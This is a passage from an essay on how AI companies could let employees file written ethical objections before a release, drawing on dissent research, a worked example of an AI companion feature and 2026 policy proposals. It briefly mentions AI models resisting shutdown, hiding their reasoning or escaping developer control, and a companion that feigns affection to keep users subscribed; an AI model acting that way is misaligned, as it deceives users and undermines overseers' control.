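Companies sometimes ask an employee to play devil's advocate, to get the benefits of dissent without needing someone who actually disagrees. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Groups discussed a problem while one member defended a minority view. In some groups, this member presented the view as their own. In others, the member openly played devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know the member's real opinion, knew that it matched the role, or knew that it didn't.

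The authentic dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three devil's advocates. Even an advocate who agreed with the argument was less useful when everyone knew they were playing a role. In a related experiment, Nemeth and other colleagues found that hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey got a similar result in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), with participants more like the members of a release committee. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three, some unanimous and some divided, and had some of the groups use a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did.

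A dissenter can be useful even when mistaken. In a 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates, with each member given only part of the relevant information. Groups that unanimously preferred the wrong candidate at the start hardly ever found the best one, but divided groups found it more often, even when all three members were initially wrong. Counting how many objections later prove right misses this benefit, because arguing over a mistaken objection can expose a problem that nobody had named.

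These experiments were short, and the job candidates had a correct ranking, unlike the question of whether feigned affection is wrong. Devil's advocates can also help. Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments in 1990 and found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply received an expert's recommendation. A company could reasonably appoint one when nobody objects, but if somebody does object, that person should write the objection and, if willing, present it.

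### The middle design, step by step

The following procedure is an illustration, and no AI company appears to use it. The numbers of days are guesses that a company would need to adjust.

1. At least 28 days before a launch, the product team gives reviewers the feature and the launch date. The rule covers any update that changes how a model treats its users, because the GPT-4o update would otherwise have escaped it. Urgent security fixes are exempt.
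2. Any employee or official outside tester may file an objection of about a page. It must name the people whom the release would wrong or the published principle that it would breach, and it must state what would answer the objection. It needs no measurement.
3. A coordinator who has no part in the launch checks that the filing contains these things, combines duplicates and writes a summary, which the objector has to approve.
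4. The launch waits until 21 days after the filing. Objections filed in the first week share one hold. A later objection still gets an answer, but it starts a new hold only if it depends on something the objector could not have known in the first week.
5. Within 10 days of the filing, a senior employee from another part of the company replies in writing. The coordinator takes this person from a rota, and their bonus can't depend on the launch. The reply must address what the objector said would answer the objection.
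6. By day 14, the objector says whether the reply settles the matter. If not, the case goes to a committee of the board, which has until day 21 to allow the launch, change it or stop it, and must give reasons.
7. The company keeps the file, publishes a yearly summary and reviews each case after release, on a date named in the reply.

If the board committee does nothing by day 21, the company may launch, and the directors' failure to decide is recorded in the file. Blocking the launch by default would be safer for users, but it would let directors stop a release simply by not acting. A company might still prefer that default for a release that could do irreversible harm.

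Published principles are useful in step 2 because the objector can quote them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, promises ChatGPT users transparency about the important rules behind its models' behaviour and the reasons for them. If OpenAI made the companion feature, a reviewer could cite this promise to argue that users deserve to know the voice is warm partly to keep them subscribing.

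The same step would be hard for someone with only a vague doubt. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off, for example, could not have written much on the form. So the coordinator should accept "users, in a way I can't yet describe" as an answer and assign a researcher to help the tester for two days.

### The companion feature, with dates

Suppose the company plans to launch the companion on Monday 3 May 2027. Two reviewers object that lonely users will become dependent on it, and two others object that it deceives those users. The coordinator combines each pair of objections into one, so the company has two objections to answer.

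| Date | Dependence | Deceit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April | Reviewers get the feature | Reviewers get the feature |
| 9 April | Filed: lonely users may be harmed, and a trial would answer it | Filed: the feature breaches the company's principle of honesty, and a redesign or a good argument would answer it |
| 19 April | Reply offers a limited release and a trial | Reply offers reminders and an argument |
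| 23 April | Both objectors accept | One accepts, one does not |
| 30 April | Nothing for the board to decide | Board committee rules |
| 3 May | Release to 10,000 people | Release with a changed script |
| 1 December | Trial results are due | Board checks whether users understand |

The hold ends on 30 April, so it doesn't delay the launch. If the product team had waited until 26 April to show reviewers the companion, and the reviewers had objected that day, the hold would have lasted until 17 May and delayed the launch by two weeks. Product teams therefore have a reason to show their work early.

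The reply to the dependence objection concedes that nobody knows whether the warm voice makes people dependent. It proposes the six-month, 6,000-volunteer trial described earlier, and a limit of 10,000 users until the results are in. If the trial shows a clear increase in dependence, the objection reopens without anyone refiling it.

This answer would cost much more than the hold. In the earlier break-even calculation, the companion's measured benefits came to $12 per user per year, so keeping 990,000 people waiting for seven months would lose about $6.9 million in benefits, some of which would have gone to lonely people. If the company refused to accept that cost, this objection would also go to the board, and the directors would have to explain why they could do without the evidence.

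According to the reply to the deceit objection, the companion will remind users in every conversation that it has no feelings, and its warmth is like that of a waiter who is paid to be warm. One objector thinks the reminders are enough, but the other objects to the performance even when users know it is one.

The dependence objection now leads to a measurement by a set date, while the deceit objection goes to people who must take a moral position and sign it. Suppose the committee decides that the companion may sound warm but may never claim to love or miss anyone. The remaining objector has lost, because the companion will still perform affection, in a milder form. But the company now has a written rule about claims of affection. If a product team breaks it two years later, the next objector can report a violation instead of starting the argument again.

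The committee has to settle the script before the trial begins, or the researchers will spend six months testing a voice the company no longer sells. In December, the company can also ask users whether they think the companion cares about them, to check a fact that its reply on deceit relied on.

### Ritual answers

Corporate governance offers some evidence on what happens when a rule requires organizations to give reasons. Since the Cadbury Report of 1992, Britain has asked listed companies to follow a governance code or explain why they don't ("comply or explain"). Investors are supposed to judge the explanation, so no regulator has to approve it.

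In *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010), Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud studied 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the governance code rose, but companies that didn't comply often gave standard explanations. Arcot and Bruno found in *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007) that companies that departed from the code because of genuine circumstances outperformed all the others. Well-run companies may simply have better reasons, so this doesn't prove that writing a good explanation improves a company. But the findings suggest that specific reasons are informative, and that a duty to explain also produces many uninformative ones.

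An AI company's written answers could easily become formulaic too. After a year, the replies might all say that the company "takes wellbeing seriously and has robust safeguards". Step 5 makes this a little harder, because the objector has said what would answer the objection and anyone can see whether the reply addresses it. The board could also read a random sample of the accepted replies, in case objectors are giving up instead of agreeing. Investors who dislike an explanation can sell their shares, but an objector can only appeal or leave, so publishing the yearly summary matters more here than in corporate governance.

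Since 2018, the UK Corporate Governance Code has asked a company to respond publicly when at least 20% of the votes at a shareholders' meeting go against the board's recommendation, and to report within six months on what it has done. Shareholders who lose the vote therefore still get an answer. An AI company could similarly send an objection straight to its board if a fifth of the reviewers signed it, even if it had already received a good reply. The two of the companion's ten reviewers who fear dependence would meet this threshold if they filed together.

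### Floods and office politics

Answering objections takes less time than managers might fear. A company that launches 50 features a year, half of which draw an objection, would spend about 63 working days of staff time on them if each objection took two and a half days to summarise and answer. That is roughly a quarter of one person's year. A technology company with young, argumentative staff might get many more objections than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, but all objections to a feature share one hold, so 30 delay it no longer than one does.

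If 600 employees campaign against a military contract, the coordinator can combine their objections into one filing, but the company shouldn't treat it as one person's opinion. The file should record how many people signed and whether they gave different reasons.

Some objectors will have selfish motives. The engineer who wants the companion's launch date could file a page about loneliness without believing it. The coordinator should ignore motives, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's panels do. The company can instead make insincere objections unrewarding by ensuring that early objections don't delay the release, late ones start a hold only if they contain new information, and the person who replies gains nothing from either outcome. Fining people for failed objections would also discourage abuse, but it would deter honest testers first, since most of their doubts will be mistaken too.

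Product teams can also use tactics to avoid objections. A manager could split the companion into six small updates, none of which seems worth an objection, or call the launch an experiment, as Google did with Bard. Reviewers should therefore be able to object to a series of updates as if it were one release.

### Retaliation

Dissent helps a group most when its members know that somebody really holds the view, but dissenting openly exposes the objector. An employee who is afraid could ask the coordinator to file the objection anonymously. The board would then hear the case from somebody who may not believe it, much like the devil's advocate in Nemeth's experiments. The coordinator can reduce this problem by confirming that a real reviewer holds the objection and passing along the reviewer's own words.

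Even if an objector's name is withheld, colleagues in a team of ten may guess it. The company could give the board a yearly list of what happened to each objector in the two years after filing, including changes in pay, duties and employment. The list would not stop a company determined to punish people, and a handful of cases proves nothing statistically. But a director could ask why three of last year's five objectors had been moved to minor projects.

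### Pressure from competitors

Commercial pressure is the most likely reason for a company to drop the procedure after adopting it. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. When Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks in November, he called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). By that standard, even a three-week delay is not trivial.

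But the effect of a delay depends on what is delayed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thought the model behind this estimate slightly understated the effect. Amodei's remark may also be right, since it concerns the race between companies. Holding back a companion feature doesn't interrupt training, and the company loses some weeks of sales only if the reviewers saw the feature late.

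Companies also accept longer delays when they think the reason is good enough. Anthropic has paused general releases, with no fixed end date, while it improves its misuse classifiers, and Constantin reports that this delayed some launches. A 21-day limit seems short by comparison. But the classifiers protect against dangers that Anthropic already ranks highly, and its managers might be less willing to delay a release over an argument about affection.

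Amodei describes how good practices can spread despite competition. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. A right to a written answer could spread this way because it directly benefits recruits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good cultural fit, which would give rivals a false idea of its importance. If Amodei's account is right, the company that moves first bears most of the burden, and it would help to start with consumer features, where three weeks matter least.

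### Amodei's plan and Microsoft's code

Two proposals from autumn 2026 would change who can stop an AI model, but neither gives an ethical objector much standing. Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on the speed of AI that improves AI, and slower AI development overall.

The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. According to the passages Lifland quotes, they would assess whether a company's safety practices and risk controls are adequate and verify that these "operate as described". They could consider the fear of dependence if the company counted dependence among its risks. The charge of deceit isn't about a risk control, so it would probably fall outside their job. But if a company published an objection procedure as one of its safety practices, the evaluators could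 protect the objector's right to an answer, without judging the ethics, by checking that the holds took place and that somebody answered the filings.

The government could also block a release that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls. The wording could cover an AI companion that made hundreds of thousands of people dependent, but not a deception that harms nobody. It is considerably broader than the draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress before October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), that draft would allow a block only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more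 than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so the draft would cover neither the deception nor the companion, however many people the companion hurt.

Amodei's waiting period would stop a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Like the two-week wait that Anthropic is trying out, the waiting period would not delay a public release. But it does show that a leading chief executive will support a delay much longer than an objection procedure would need, and one that starts automatically, without a failed test or an accusation against anyone.

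On 14 September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own MAI models for six weeks of public consultation. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The code ranks above the policies of businesses that deploy a model, which rank above users' preferences (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). A model must fail at its task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code.

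Under that last rule, breaking a principle is worse than not finishing the task. A company could apply the same rule to itself and miss a launch date rather than breach its published principles. Microsoft's draft doesn't go that far. Hennis notes that the draft governs how models behave and does not replace the company's safety, legal or governance processes. Microsoft was not yet using it in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

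Microsoft's staff could still cite the code as a published principle if they objected to a release. The code would help them most against a model that hid things from its overseers or ignored an order to stop. The companion does neither, since it feigns affection on its overseers' instructions and they could switch it off at any time.
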